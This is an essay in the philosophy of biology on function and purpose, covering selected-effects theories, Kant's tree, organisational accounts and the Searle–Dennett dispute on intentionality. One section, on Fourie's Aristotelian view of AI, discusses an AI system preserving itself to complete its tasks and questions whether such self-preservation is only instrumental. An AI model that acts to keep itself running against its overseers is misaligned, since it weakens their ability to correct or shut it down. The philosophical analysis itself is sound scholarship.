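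Millikan also argues that definitions based on present abilities still depend on history. On such a definition, a mouse's running is for escaping from cats because, in normal conditions, it tends to get the mouse away from them. The normal conditions seem to be those in which running helped earlier mice survive. They can't be the conditions most mice are in, because if someone threw every mouse except one called Amos into outer space, the normal conditions for Amos would be those of outer space, where he would mainly tend to explode. Nor can they be the conditions in which mice do best, since those include a world without cats.

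In 2001 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies objected that selected-effects theories make malfunction impossible. If only things with the ability that selection favoured count as hearts, then something that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a defective one. *Malfunction defended* (Sullivan-Bissett 2017) replies that membership of a functional kind depends on two conditions, one of which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns structure. Neander and Alex Rosenberg proposed classifying a trait by its line of descent, divided where selection for a given effect starts or stops (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). This answers Davies, because a diseased heart has the same ancestors as a healthy one and so still counts as a heart.

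### How recent the selection must be

A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flying, but they are no longer for flying. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts as a trait's functions only the effects for which selection has recently maintained it. Penguins that swim badly have long left fewer young, so the flippers are for swimming. An emu's tiny wings have also lost the function of flight, and may have no function at all.

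This restriction causes trouble when a trait stops varying. Suppose every animal in some population has had equally good eyelids for the last thousand generations. Selection has had no worse eyelids to remove, so on Godfrey-Smith's view eyelids would no longer be for protecting eyes. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002) instead requires that selection once favoured the trait for the effect, perhaps long ago, and that the effect has recently helped organisms with the trait. On this account the eyelids are still for protecting eyes, and the penguin's flippers are still not for flight. The problem may be uncommon in practice, since harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them.

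Selection can also keep a trait at a low frequency, if the trait is an advantage only while it is rare. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males look like females. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that such cases are widespread, and that citing a single selected effect often fails to explain why a trait is there. Garson replies that a function is only part of the explanation, and that it explains why some animals have the trait without implying that most do. On this view, a function claim is more modest than "animals have hearts because hearts pump" suggests, but it is still a claim about why something exists.

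### Selection without reproduction

Brain cells do not have offspring in the way that zebras do, but some last longer than others because of their shape or connections. Garson thinks this kind of selection can give them functions too. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it either to reproduce more than its rivals or to outlast them. For example, an infant may try several cries and find that a piercing one brings its father most reliably. If the infant keeps that cry and drops the others for this reason, its function is to attract the father. The theory would also cover the dog that learned to run to the door at the jingle of keys, a case that theories requiring copying leave out.

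Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson first replied that selection happens only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of survival, whereas rocks on a beach erode separately. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson answered that each rock in the pile affects only its neighbours, and critics responded with examples of rocks in a landslide and in a tumbling machine, where any rock may hit any other.

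Garson now requires that members of a population affect one another by using common resources. When two mice race for one food pellet, the winner leaves nothing for the loser, but a hard rock that smashes a soft one uses up nothing the soft one needed. This answer is better than the earlier ones because it describes something that rivals in natural selection usually do. But it fits the infant example less well, since two ways of crying don't obviously use up anything, unless the father's attention counts as a resource.

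### Clay crystals

Some lifeless things also meet the requirement of reproduction. In *The Blind Watchmaker* Dawkins described how clay might evolve, an idea he took from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. A growing crystal repeats its flaws layer by layer, and when it breaks, the pieces seed new crystals with the same flaws. If one pattern makes clay sticky, the clay might dam a stream. It then dries out behind the dam, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more sticky clay. In 1991 the philosopher Mark Bedau argued that crystals could undergo natural selection in this way without acquiring any purposes, and a crystal that fails to stick does not seem defective.

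Garson cites the crystals to show that the traditional theory also assigns functions to too many things. But his own new condition does not clearly exclude them. Crystals growing in the same stream use the same dissolved minerals, so each leaves less for the others. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine raises the same problem. It duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps, and smooth bearings fall in more often. If a bearing in a gap keeps others out, the bearings are competing for a resource.

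One response is to accept that the stickiness has a function, though a very simple one. Pierrick Bourrat recommends a similar response to the rocks, which he would count as an uninteresting case. Garson objects that a definition of function should respect how biologists use the word, and biologists do not say that crystals malfunction. But they rarely have reason to discuss evolving clay. In the random-code experiments, idle code seemed to last because it protected a copying loop. Anyone who says the code is for protecting the loop has little reason to treat sticky clay differently.

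Bedau drew another conclusion, that purposes involve value. A heart's pumping is good for the animal, whereas nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Requiring value excludes the crystals, but it also raises the question of what makes things go well for a plant, which Wright's later theory left open. An answer that mentions only survival and reproduction would apply to the crystals too.

### Functions without history

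Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that a thing's function explains why it is there. He argues that it helps explain how a larger system does something. An assembly line can build a car because one worker fits the doors, another fits the wheels, and so on, and fitting doors is the first worker's function on the line. Likewise, the heart has the function of pumping because its ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

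A part has a function only relative to an explanation that breaks some ability of the whole down into simpler abilities, and the part must actually have the simpler ability that the explanation assigns to it. Its function does not depend on any maker or ancestor. This is useful for studying fossils. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that palaeontologists generally cannot discover what selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can ask what its jaw would have enabled it to do.

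Cummins had another reason for leaving out history. If a mutation changes an animal's genes, its descendants inherit the change whether or not it is useful. Selection may remove some genetic plans and spare others, but it does not alter the plans. He concluded that a structure's usefulness does not explain why an organism has it. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies, much as Neander replied to Sober, that usefulness affects which plans survive to produce later organisms. Garson, who sides with Sober about individual animals, thinks that biologists who explain stripes by flies want to know why zebras have stripes, not why a particular zebra does.

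In a second argument, Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no predators, and flight merely wastes energy. He says their wings would still be for flying, because we would still need to explain their flight in terms of their wings. McClamrock answers that the wings' function depends on flying having helped earlier pigeons. This answer works at first, but on Godfrey-Smith's view the wings would eventually lose that function while the pigeons were still flying. Cummins's verdict seems better for explaining how pigeons fly, and Godfrey-Smith's for explaining why they still have wings.

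Cummins's account excludes malfunction. A part must be able to pump to have pumping as its function, so a heart that can no longer pump has lost that function and has not failed at it. He allows that people also assign functions according to what a designer intended, and that a thing may be unable to perform such a function. But he thinks scientists explaining brains and organisms have no use for that sense of function.

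Cummins's account also applies very widely. Millikan points out that, by his definition, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle. The heart's thumping could have a function too, because it helps explain the rhythm of the noise the circulatory system makes. Cummins replies that this explanation is trivial. In his view, talk of functions is worthwhile when simple parts, organised in a complicated way, produce an ability quite unlike their own, whereas here one noise only contributes to another. He accepts that this is a matter of degree.

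Millikan does not regard Cummins as a rival. She says he defines what it is to function *as* something, while she defines what it is to *have* a function. A rock can function as a paperweight without having that function, and a broken can opener still has the function of opening cans even though it can't open them. This distinction settles much of the dispute, though perhaps not all of it. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists also need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies work, and that Cummins's original definition does not supply it.

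### The frog and the pellets

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes. The thing is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at lead pellets that an experimenter rolls past it. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the snapping is for catching insects, but a success if it is for catching small, dark, moving things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection cannot determine whether a frog's snapping is directed at insects or at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were insects, so frogs that snapped at one also snapped at the other and left the same number of young under either description.

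In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober had already distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of these are green. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because the balls got through due to their size. They would still reach the bottom if they were painted red. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping but not for thumping, although every heart that pumped also thumped.

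The distinction seems to favour insects in the frog's case. Food in their stomachs helped frogs leave more young, and a small, dark, moving object without food would not have. But size, darkness and movement also had an effect, unlike the colour of the balls, because they triggered the tongue. The distinction therefore answers Fodor's argument that selection cannot distinguish coextensive properties, but it does not choose between two properties that both mattered, at different stages of the same process.

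Millikan concentrates on the later stage, the system that catches prey. That system could do its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so she holds that the frog's visual signal represents frog food. Neander thinks scientific accounts of vision suggest that the signal represents visible features, because vision must register an object's surface before an animal can respond to anything hidden, such as the object's food value. An account of functions may not need to choose between these views. When a pellet triggers the tongue, the part of the brain that detects small moving things has worked correctly, but the feeding system as a whole has failed. Determining what the frog takes the pellet to be requires a further argument.

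Fodor later made a more general objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), where he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that only a mind or a law of nature could distinguish selection for one property from selection for another that always accompanies it. Natural selection has no mind, and they denied that there are laws about which traits it favours. The toy is a good reply. The balls fall because of their size, whether or not anyone notices, and this requires no special law about toys. Hearts were likewise selected for circulating blood, because that kept animals alive.

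### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning killed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned other matter nearby into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognised them, because it had never met them. Critics later used the example against theories that ground functions and thoughts in selection. Swampman's heart pumps just as Davidson's did, but Swampman has no ancestors, so these theories imply that pumping is not its heart's function.

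Millikan accepts this result, and had already used a similar example. She compares the replica's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. Organs as complicated as hearts are a reliable sign of a history of selection, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but being an acid is not the same as turning litmus paper red. David Papineau similarly compares Swampman to an imaginary liquid that looks like water but is not H2O, though he admits that if many Swampmen really existed, they would be evidence against the theory.

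*Teleosemantics and Swampman* repeats Dretske's example that makes the result easier to accept. A whirlwind assembles a perfect replica of Dretske's Toyota, and the needle on its fuel gauge moves as the tank empties. Dretske expected people to agree that showing how much fuel is left is not this needle's function. Opinions may differ, however, and a driver who came to rely on the gauge would soon give it that function.

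Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real cases like Swampman's. At some point a mutation gave an animal the first inner state that responded to something in its surroundings and led it to behave usefully. Its young inherited the state and behaved the same way. On a selected-effects theory, the state could represent something in the young but not in the parent, which had acquired it by chance.

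This consequence is acceptable for functions, since the bitter leaves also acquired their function only after the first mutation. It is harder to accept for thoughts, because Swampman would presumably insist that its thoughts were about something.

Swampman's heart also poses a difficulty for Millikan's view that the comparison with gold does not remove. Suppose the heart stops after a week. On her view nothing has malfunctioned, because the heart was never for anything. A doctor would still try to restart it because Swampman would otherwise die. The doctor would have the same reason with any other patient, and it doesn't depend on what hearts did for anyone's ancestors.

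### Plantinga's designer

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that proper function makes sense only if there is a designer. He accepted that hearts and eyes really can work properly or fail to, and tried to show that no naturalistic definition captures this. He concluded that anyone who believes in proper function has a reason to believe in God.

Plantinga argued against selected-effects theories by imagining a dictator whose scientists induce a mutation in some of his victims. The mutation leaves them almost blind and makes using their eyes extremely painful. The regime kills people who lack the mutation, so it spreads. After several generations, people have these eyes because such eyes kept their ancestors alive. By the selected-effects definition, the eyes seem to be working properly when they cause pain and show almost nothing, which Plantinga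 thought absurd.

A selected-effects theorist could reply that the regime's killing favoured being spared, and that the eyes still have their older function of seeing, which they now perform badly. But this reply weakens with each generation if only recent selection counts. It may be better to accept that the eyes have acquired a dreadful function. A trait can work as selection favoured and still be bad for the animal. In a milder example from nature, Cummins notes that the proper working of the sex organs kills certain salmon.

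Appealing to a designer does not show that proper function is good for the creature. The dictator's scientists designed the mutation, and the eyes do exactly what the scientists wanted. If design determines proper function, these eyes work properly on Plantinga's view too. He could answer that God's design takes priority, but he would then need to explain why the earlier designer's wishes count for more. If the reason is that God wanted people to see well and live well, then God's design takes priority because its result is good, and the appeal to design has not explained that goodness.

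### A standard or a record

Millikan calls "defective" a normative notion, meaning that it measures a thing against a standard. A short monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective one. On her view, a heart that cannot pump is defective because its history sets a standard that it fails to meet. Swampman's heart has no such history, so nothing it does could count as failure.

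Someone who takes this standard to be real can say that a heart would be defective even if nobody had ever studied hearts or cared about them. Garson applies this to medicine, holding that whether attention deficit hyperactivity disorder involves a dysfunction depends on how the relevant traits evolved, not just on what a society finds inconvenient. But anyone who holds this view must accept that meeting a standard can harm the animal it applies to, as with the salmon, and that no standard applies to Swampman's heart. They must also explain why past success should set a standard for the present.

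The opposite answer is that selection leaves only a record of which effects helped which ancestors. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, calls the strong normativity that some philosophers derive from such histories "metaphysically unsupportable". Davies and Arno Wouters think biologists do not need malfunction as a theoretical notion. On this view, saying that a heart is supposed to pump just means that hearts spread because they pumped, and a heart attack is bad because someone may die, not because the heart has stopped doing what ancestral hearts did. Anyone who holds this view must find another source for every standard that seems to be more than a record. This matters most for beliefs if Millikan is right that their truth or falsity depends on functions.

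Many defenders of selected effects are closer to the second answer than they sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that those who use functions to explain thought generally take functional norms to be descriptive, so that no "ought" follows from them alone. Garson says that by "normative" he means only that a trait can fail to perform its function. That is enough for a mind-independent distinction between hearts that can do what hearts were selected for and hearts that can't.

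If a valley gets 40 per cent less rain than usual, the rain has not failed at anything. A selected function provides more than an average does, because it identifies the effect that explains why the thing exists. But that explanation does not by itself give the thing a task. Suppose a family survived a famine by smuggling, and taught each generation to smuggle because it had kept the previous one alive. A granddaughter who gives it up has departed from the practice that explains why she is there, but she has not thereby done anything wrong or failed at anything she wanted.

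The comparison is imperfect because she has aims of her own and a heart does not, but it separates two meanings of "supposed to." Selection can determine what a heart is for, and whether the heart can do it, regardless of anyone's opinion. It does not follow that pumping is the heart's own aim, or that success matters to the heart. If a purpose is genuine only when success matters to the thing that has it, a history of selection is not enough to make a purpose genuine.

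## Self-maintenance as a source of purposes of one's own

In another tradition, purpose depends on what a thing is doing now, not on its history. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, a tree lasts only while it keeps drawing up water, making sugar and replacing its leaves. On this view, a thing has purposes of its own when its activity keeps it in existence.

### Kant's tree

The main example in Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) is a tree, which Kant calls "cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own sort of wood. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree produces leaves, and repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

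Kant sets two conditions for a natural purpose, his term for a natural thing that we have to think of as organised for an end. Its parts must be possible only in relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition, because its wheels move one another but do not make one another, and it cannot replace a lost wheel.

A natural purpose has what Kant calls inner purposiveness, which he contrasts with mere usefulness to something else. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left sandy plains where pines grow well. The sand is useful to the pines, but that does not show that it is there for them. Even this relative purposiveness depends on the pines having inner purposiveness, since sand that only buried some rocks would not have been useful to anything.

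In §§75-77 of the *Critique*, Kant argues that human beings can make sense of a tree only by thinking of it as the product of a cause with intentions. He does not conclude that only such a cause could have produced the tree, or that trees really have purposes. He says that we add the concept of purpose in thought to guide our investigations, rather than observing purposes in nature. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass without intentions, but also presumptuous to say that no hidden mechanism could produce one.

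Krohs (2023), in *Function*, connects this caution with Kant's view that causes form a one-way series, so an effect cannot also cause its own cause. Plans seem to be an exception. For example, rent is an effect of building a house, but the thought of that rent led someone to build it. The parts of a tree depend on one another, so on Kant's view we can understand them only by supposing that an idea of the whole tree came first.

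Taking time into account makes the circle less puzzling. Leaves that open this April feed the roots, which supply the leaves that open next April, and each step is an ordinary cause of the next. But Hannah Ginsborg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, thinks the circle was never the main obstacle to a mechanical explanation, because Kant held that clocks need explaining by purposes too. On her reading, the obstacle is that the powers of matter alone do not account for such an arrangement. Natural selection provides much of the missing explanation.

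Even with the obstacle removed, whether the tree has a purpose depends on what counts as one. If having an inner purpose just means having parts that produce and sustain one another, then trees have one, and Kant's "as if" is unnecessary. If a purpose requires a prior idea, as Kant assumed, then explaining the tree without such an idea means explaining it without a purpose.

### Metabolism and need

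In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that organisms have real purposes. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who from the early 1950s described organisms in terms of freedom and necessity. Unlike a bronze statue, which consists of the same metal year after year, an animal keeps its form while replacing its matter. It is therefore free of any particular portion of matter, but it must keep taking in more or die. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own existence, which makes food good for it and danger bad.

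The need is real whether or not anyone observes it, but the concern is harder to establish. Jonas thought we can recognise concern in other organisms because we know from experience what it is like to be a living body with needs. That is a fair reason for attributing hunger to a dog, but a much weaker one for attributing concern to moss.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela arrived at a similar picture of organisms without appealing to inner experience. They called living things autopoietic, or self-producing. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network running, including the boundary that holds it together. For example, a cell's membrane keeps certain chemicals concentrated enough to react, and the reactions help make the membrane.

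According to *Living systems*, a critique of later uses of this theory, the theory at first treated life like any other natural phenomenon, as something that occurs without goals or intentions. But by 2002 Varela was writing with Weber that organisms are subjects with purposes and values. Getting from self-production to purpose takes a further argument, because two biologists could agree about every reaction in a cell and still disagree about whether the cell has purposes.

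### Three conditions for a function

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to supply one. They argue that a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if

1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S,
2. T is a product of that organisation, which also helps to maintain it, and
3. S is differentiated, meaning that it produces different parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

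The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping keeps the body alive, and the body grew the heart and now nourishes its muscle. The body also has lungs, kidneys and other organs that help keep it alive in other ways. If the heart did not pump, the body would die and the heart with it, so the heart is there because it pumps. This satisfies Wright's formula, but the explanation lies in the animal's own life rather than its ancestors' lives.

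The requirement that the system produce the trait excludes oxygen. An animal needs oxygen but does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but deny that it has a function. Under Wright's formula, in contrast, the oxygen in the blood has the function of releasing energy.

Under the definition in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011), a trait has a function only if it maintains the whole system, so a cancer has none, because it damages the body it grows in. Some earlier versions of the account defined a function as an effect by which a trait brings about its own continued existence or reproduction. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno point out that this could give a cancer a function, because a cancer is good at reproducing itself.

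The definition does count holding up glasses as a function of the nose. If glasses help someone get about and find food, a nose that holds them up helps maintain the body that maintains the nose. Mossio and colleagues accept this, but they call the function secondary. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, which it does in a simpler way of life without glasses. They allow that the heart's thump could likewise have a secondary function if doctors use it for diagnosis. This position is consistent, but it gives up the usual view that noses hold up glasses only by accident.

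Malfunction is a difficulty for this account, as it was for Cummins, because a heart that has stopped pumping no longer maintains anything. Mossio and colleagues answer that functions belong to classes of system. Human beings live by circulating blood, so a heart that has stopped fails by the standard of that class. But something has to make the patient a member of the class even while the heart is not pumping. Ancestry is an obvious candidate, but relying on it would bring back some of the history the account was meant to do without.

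### Where history and organisation disagree

On a selected-effects theory, the bitterness of the first plant with bitter leaves is a lucky accident and has no function. On the organisational account, it has a function as soon as it keeps caterpillars away, because it then helps to maintain the plant that makes it. For the same reason, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping as soon as it starts to beat.

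Selected-effects theorists can still attribute a function to some traits that have stopped being useful. They can say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring flies even in a zoo without any, whereas Mossio and colleagues would say that the stripes *had* that function. Both approaches can agree that an emu's wings, long useless for flight, are no longer for flying.

Reproductive organs are a harder case for the organisational account. A father's body makes sperm, but the sperm does not keep him alive. It helps produce a child, whose body did not make it. So no single organism both produces the sperm and benefits from it in the way the definition requires. The philosopher Craig Delancey concluded in 2006 that there must be two kinds of function with separate definitions, one for sustaining an individual and one for reproducing it.

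Saborido and colleagues try to keep a single definition. A woman of sixty has replaced much of the matter she had at six, and her shape has changed. They argue that she is still the same self-maintaining organisation because each stage of her life physically passed its organisation to the next. Parents also pass their organisation to their children through material from their bodies. Parent and child can therefore count as stages of one longer-lasting organisation, which sperm help to maintain.

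Reproduction obviously differs from an individual's survival, since a mother and her daughter can be alive at the same time, unlike a woman and her younger self. Saborido and colleagues do not think this difference matters, because they are asking only whether an organisation continues. But their reply makes it less clear whose purposes these are. If the sex organs that kill some salmon help to maintain something, they maintain a line of salmon, not the dying fish. The account can therefore give the organs a function, but it cannot also say that the function serves the individual's continued existence.

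### What flames and hurricanes lack

A candle flame vaporises the wax it burns and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. It also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. A hurricane sustains itself too, as long as the sea supplies enough warmth. Moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, and the rising air draws in more moist air below.

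Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves, but deny that their parts have functions. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but together they form a single structure that maintains itself in one way, with nothing like the division of labour between a heart and a kidney. This argument is convincing for the flame, but the hurricane is a less clear case. Air flows inwards near the sea and upwards in the ring of cloud around the eye, and each flow depends on the other. One could describe the two flows as making different contributions to keeping the storm going.

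Even if the flame's parts have no functions, the flame as a whole may have a purpose. Mossio and colleagues hold that self-maintenance is enough to set a standard for what a system does. Saborido and colleagues say the flame "must behave in a specific way", because otherwise it would go out. This standard does not depend on an observer's interests, which is an advantage over choosing some effect and calling it the goal.

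But "must" here means only that the flame would otherwise go out. A snowman must stay cold to last, but that does not make lasting its goal. Mossio and colleagues could reply that the flame helps to create the conditions it needs, whereas the snowman does nothing to keep itself cold. That difference is real, but it shows that burning is better for the flame than going out only if we also assume that continuing to exist is good for whatever maintains itself.

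Survival usually matters to the animals we know best, which makes the premise tempting. But unlike a flame that survives a draught, a dog that recovers from an illness can go on to enjoy its life. If "good for" is defined as "helps to maintain", a draught is bad for the flame only in the sense that it tends to put it out. People also have ends other than survival. A hunger striker may understand exactly what her body needs and still want something else more.

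Living things can also respond when their survival is threatened. A flame shrinks as it runs out of wax, whereas a bacterium running out of food can detect changes in the chemicals around it and adjust its swimming. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone is all or nothing, because a system either keeps itself going or does not. He thought that things can go better or worse for a system only if it can also detect when it is getting close to breaking down and act to prevent it.

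This proposal combines self-maintenance with the kind of control that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described. A homing torpedo, which corrects its course, has only the control, and a flame has only the self-maintenance, since it does not adjust its behaviour to avoid going out. A bacterium has both. It adjusts its behaviour in ways that keep it alive, and success benefits it, at least in the modest sense that it can continue doing so. This is the best case for attributing ends of its own to something that presumably feels nothing, though it does not show that the bacterium cares whether it survives.

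### A sterile ant and a self-repairing robot

Most worker ants never breed, and in some species they cannot. Such an ant does not reproduce itself as Kant's tree does, but its organs sustain one another and it looks for food. On the organisational account, it therefore has ends of its own, and its gut has the function of digesting food whether or not the ant has descendants.

In some ant species in South-East Asia, workers defend the colony by bursting their bodies and covering attackers in a sticky, toxic fluid. Bursting cannot help maintain the ant. A selected-effects theory can explain it, because workers share genes with the relatives they protect. On the organisational account, bursting has a function only if the colony is treated as a self-maintaining system and the worker as one of its parts. Saborido and colleagues are open to treating even an ecosystem this way, with pollination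 as one of the functions within it.

The ant would then be a system with its own ends and also a part that serves the colony. Kant similarly said that we can regard each leaf of a tree as a separate plant living on the rest. This is mostly a choice of description for a leaf, but it matters more for the ant because what preserves the colony can kill the ant.

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean a warehouse. The robot returns to its charger when its battery is low, and it replaces its worn wheels with new ones from a cupboard. The wheels help to keep the robot going, but a factory made them. By the organisational definition, they are therefore useful to the robot in the way that food is useful to an animal, but they do not yet have functions that belong to the robot.

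Now suppose the robot also collects scrap metal and makes its own wheels, motors and circuits, as well as the parts of its workshop. It seems to meet all three conditions. Peter McLaughlin, who defends a related account of function, would accept this result. Saborido and colleagues quote his view that even a non-organic system could have a good of its own if it reproduced itself. For McLaughlin, self-reproduction includes continually renewing one's own parts.

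The robot's ability to survive a long shutdown does not show that it has no ends of its own, if a plant can have them. With a flat battery, the robot could stand in a corner for ten years and start again when someone charged it, whereas most animals begin to decay soon after they stop working. This difference might make the robot seem to lack the need that Jonas described, but seeds have also sprouted after centuries of almost complete inactivity.

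### Whether a made thing can have intrinsic ends

Aristotelians would object that the robot is an artefact. They distinguish intrinsic purposiveness, where a thing has ends of its own, from extrinsic purposiveness, where it serves the ends of a maker or user. An oak grows and feeds by its own nature. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose as a bed comes from the people who make it and sleep in it.

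Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this distinction to advanced AI systems and classes them as complex artefacts with several layers. The hardware is the material for a trained model, and the model is the material for a service that people use. Designers, trainers and users may impose different ends at different layers, and these may conflict. Fourie grants that such a system may modify itself or contain feedback loops, but argues that it does so within the ends people imposed on it.

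The paper uses this to explain why an AI system might try to preserve itself. Aristotle described some things as necessary only given an end. A saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Similarly, a system has to keep running if it is to finish a long task. Its self-preservation would then serve the imposed task rather than be an end of its own. The warehouse robot, too, may recharge only so that it can keep cleaning.

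This is a good reason not to treat every case of self-preservation as evidence of intrinsic ends, but the same reasoning could apply to animals. Selection favoured salmon that lived long enough to spawn, so one could say that a salmon's feeding also serves a further result. If its feeding can still be for its own good, we can't conclude that the robot has no good of its own just because recharging helps it clean.

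Whether an artefact can have intrinsic ends depends partly on what "artefact" means. If it means anything that someone has made, then it seems an artefact can have them. Suppose a chemist assembles an exact copy of a pond bacterium, molecule by molecule. Both bacteria feed, repair themselves and swim towards sugar. If the original has ends of its own, it would be strange to deny them to the copy just because a chemist made it.

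An Aristotelian could answer that the chemist has only assembled the materials of a natural thing, and that the result is not an artefact in the relevant sense. An artefact would then be a thing whose characteristic activity has no source within it. On this definition no artefact can have intrinsic ends, but we would have to look at how the robot works, and not just at whether someone built it, to know whether it is an artefact.

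Fourie also argues that the ends of AI systems do not arise from the nature of silicon or algorithms. But an oak's ends do not arise from the nature of carbon either. On the organisational account, they arise from how its parts produce and maintain one another. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* identifies this as the account's main departure from Kant, whose notion of purpose required an idea of the whole to guide the parts. If organisms can have purposes without such an idea, an engineer's idea of the robot should not prevent it from having purposes too.

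Artefacts therefore usually lack intrinsic purposiveness, but not because they are artefacts. Watches and beds do not make or repair themselves, and today's AI systems generally do not build and maintain the computers they run on. The organisational account thus supports Fourie's verdict about AI systems, but for a different reason.

A thing can also serve someone else's ends while having its own. Kant mentions that people use horses for riding. A breeder may have chosen a horse's parents for that purpose, and the horse would not exist without that choice, but the grass it eats still keeps it alive.

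## Original and derived intentionality: Dennett against Searle

People could agree tomorrow to change what a red triangle on a road sign means, but a horse's hunger does not depend on what its rider wants from it. Searle and Dennett argued through the 1980s and into the 1990s about whether this contrast separates minds from everything people make, including machines that seem to plan.

### A thought, a sentence and a river

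In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three statements about thirst. The first is "I am thirsty," said by someone who has drunk nothing all day. If it is true, the speaker has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and Searle calls that feeling's intentionality intrinsic. The second, "My lawn is thirsty," is only a figure of speech, because grass has no desires. The third is that the French words *j'ai grand soif* mean "I am very thirsty." This is literally true, but only because French speakers use the words that way, and the same words could have meant something else or nothing. The French sentence really is about thirst, but its intentionality is derived from that of its users.

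Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Searle's example, similar to the lawn, of water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill by looking for the easiest way down. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and stresses that it is not a kind of intentionality at all.

The term "original intentionality" comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who uses it in *Semantic engines* (1981) for meaning that something has in its own right, unlike the borrowed meaning of writing and smoke signals. Searle's word "intrinsic" could wrongly suggest that a thought about Paris has nothing to do with Paris. He says he means only real intentionality, as opposed to the mere appearance of it or intentionality that results from how other people use something. He attributes it to human beings and some other animals as part of their biology, and is unsure about fleas and grasshoppers.

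Searle argues that anyone who denies the difference between real and as-if intentionality will end up finding minds everywhere. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so one can describe anything as following a rule. One could then say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows the rule S = ½gt² to do so. Searle also cites a pharmacology article that credits the gut with "decision making ability", and asks whether anyone seriously thinks the gut decides things as a brain does.

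Hauser replies that people already recognise degrees of metaphor. "The computer recognised the print command" seems much less figurative than "The computer erased my files because it hates me", since the computer behaves a good deal like something that recognises commands and very little like something that hates. This is a fair answer to the example of the stone, because one can doubt that the line is sharp and still put stones and people on different sides of it. But it does not show that the recognising is the computer's own, because programmers decided what would count as a print command.

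### The argument about artefacts

Computers seem to belong with the French sentence. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain the appeal of this view with a series of examples. A printed encyclopedia contains information about Napoleon only because people made it for looking things up. If someone loads the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think there is a person at the other end, but the computer is still a reference tool. A chess program has states that are about the position on the board, and it has the goal of winning, but people made it to give them a game. The general argument seems to be this:

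1. An artefact's states are about something, or aim at something, only because of how people design, use or interpret the artefact.
2. Meanings and aims that depend on other people in this way are not the artefact's own.
3. So no artefact has meanings or aims of its own, however sophisticated it is.

Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and its weak point is the generalisation from books and simple programs to every possible artefact. Haugeland had already questioned that generalisation in 1981. A book pays no attention to what is written in it, which is one reason we attribute its claims to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and revise them in the light of contrary evidence, so they would seem to be its own.

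Searle would not accept behaviour as the test. He imagines engineers who know enough about the brain to build conscious robots for a production line. The robots turn out to be miserable, so the engineers replace them with unconscious ones that behave exactly the same way. Searle concludes that behaviour is irrelevant to whether a mental state exists. But his example also counts against the argument about artefacts, because the first robots are artefacts and their misery is surely their own. So Searle's real objection to ordinary computers is that they lack whatever in brains causes consciousness, not that people made them.

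### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett's reply, in a 1987 essay, starts with a much simpler machine, an American drinks machine with a device for detecting quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which means, loosely speaking, "This is a US quarter." The device sometimes enters Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc, and we call that a mistake. The laws of physics don't make it a mistake, since a slug with the right weight, size and composition triggers Q just as reliably as a quarter does. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

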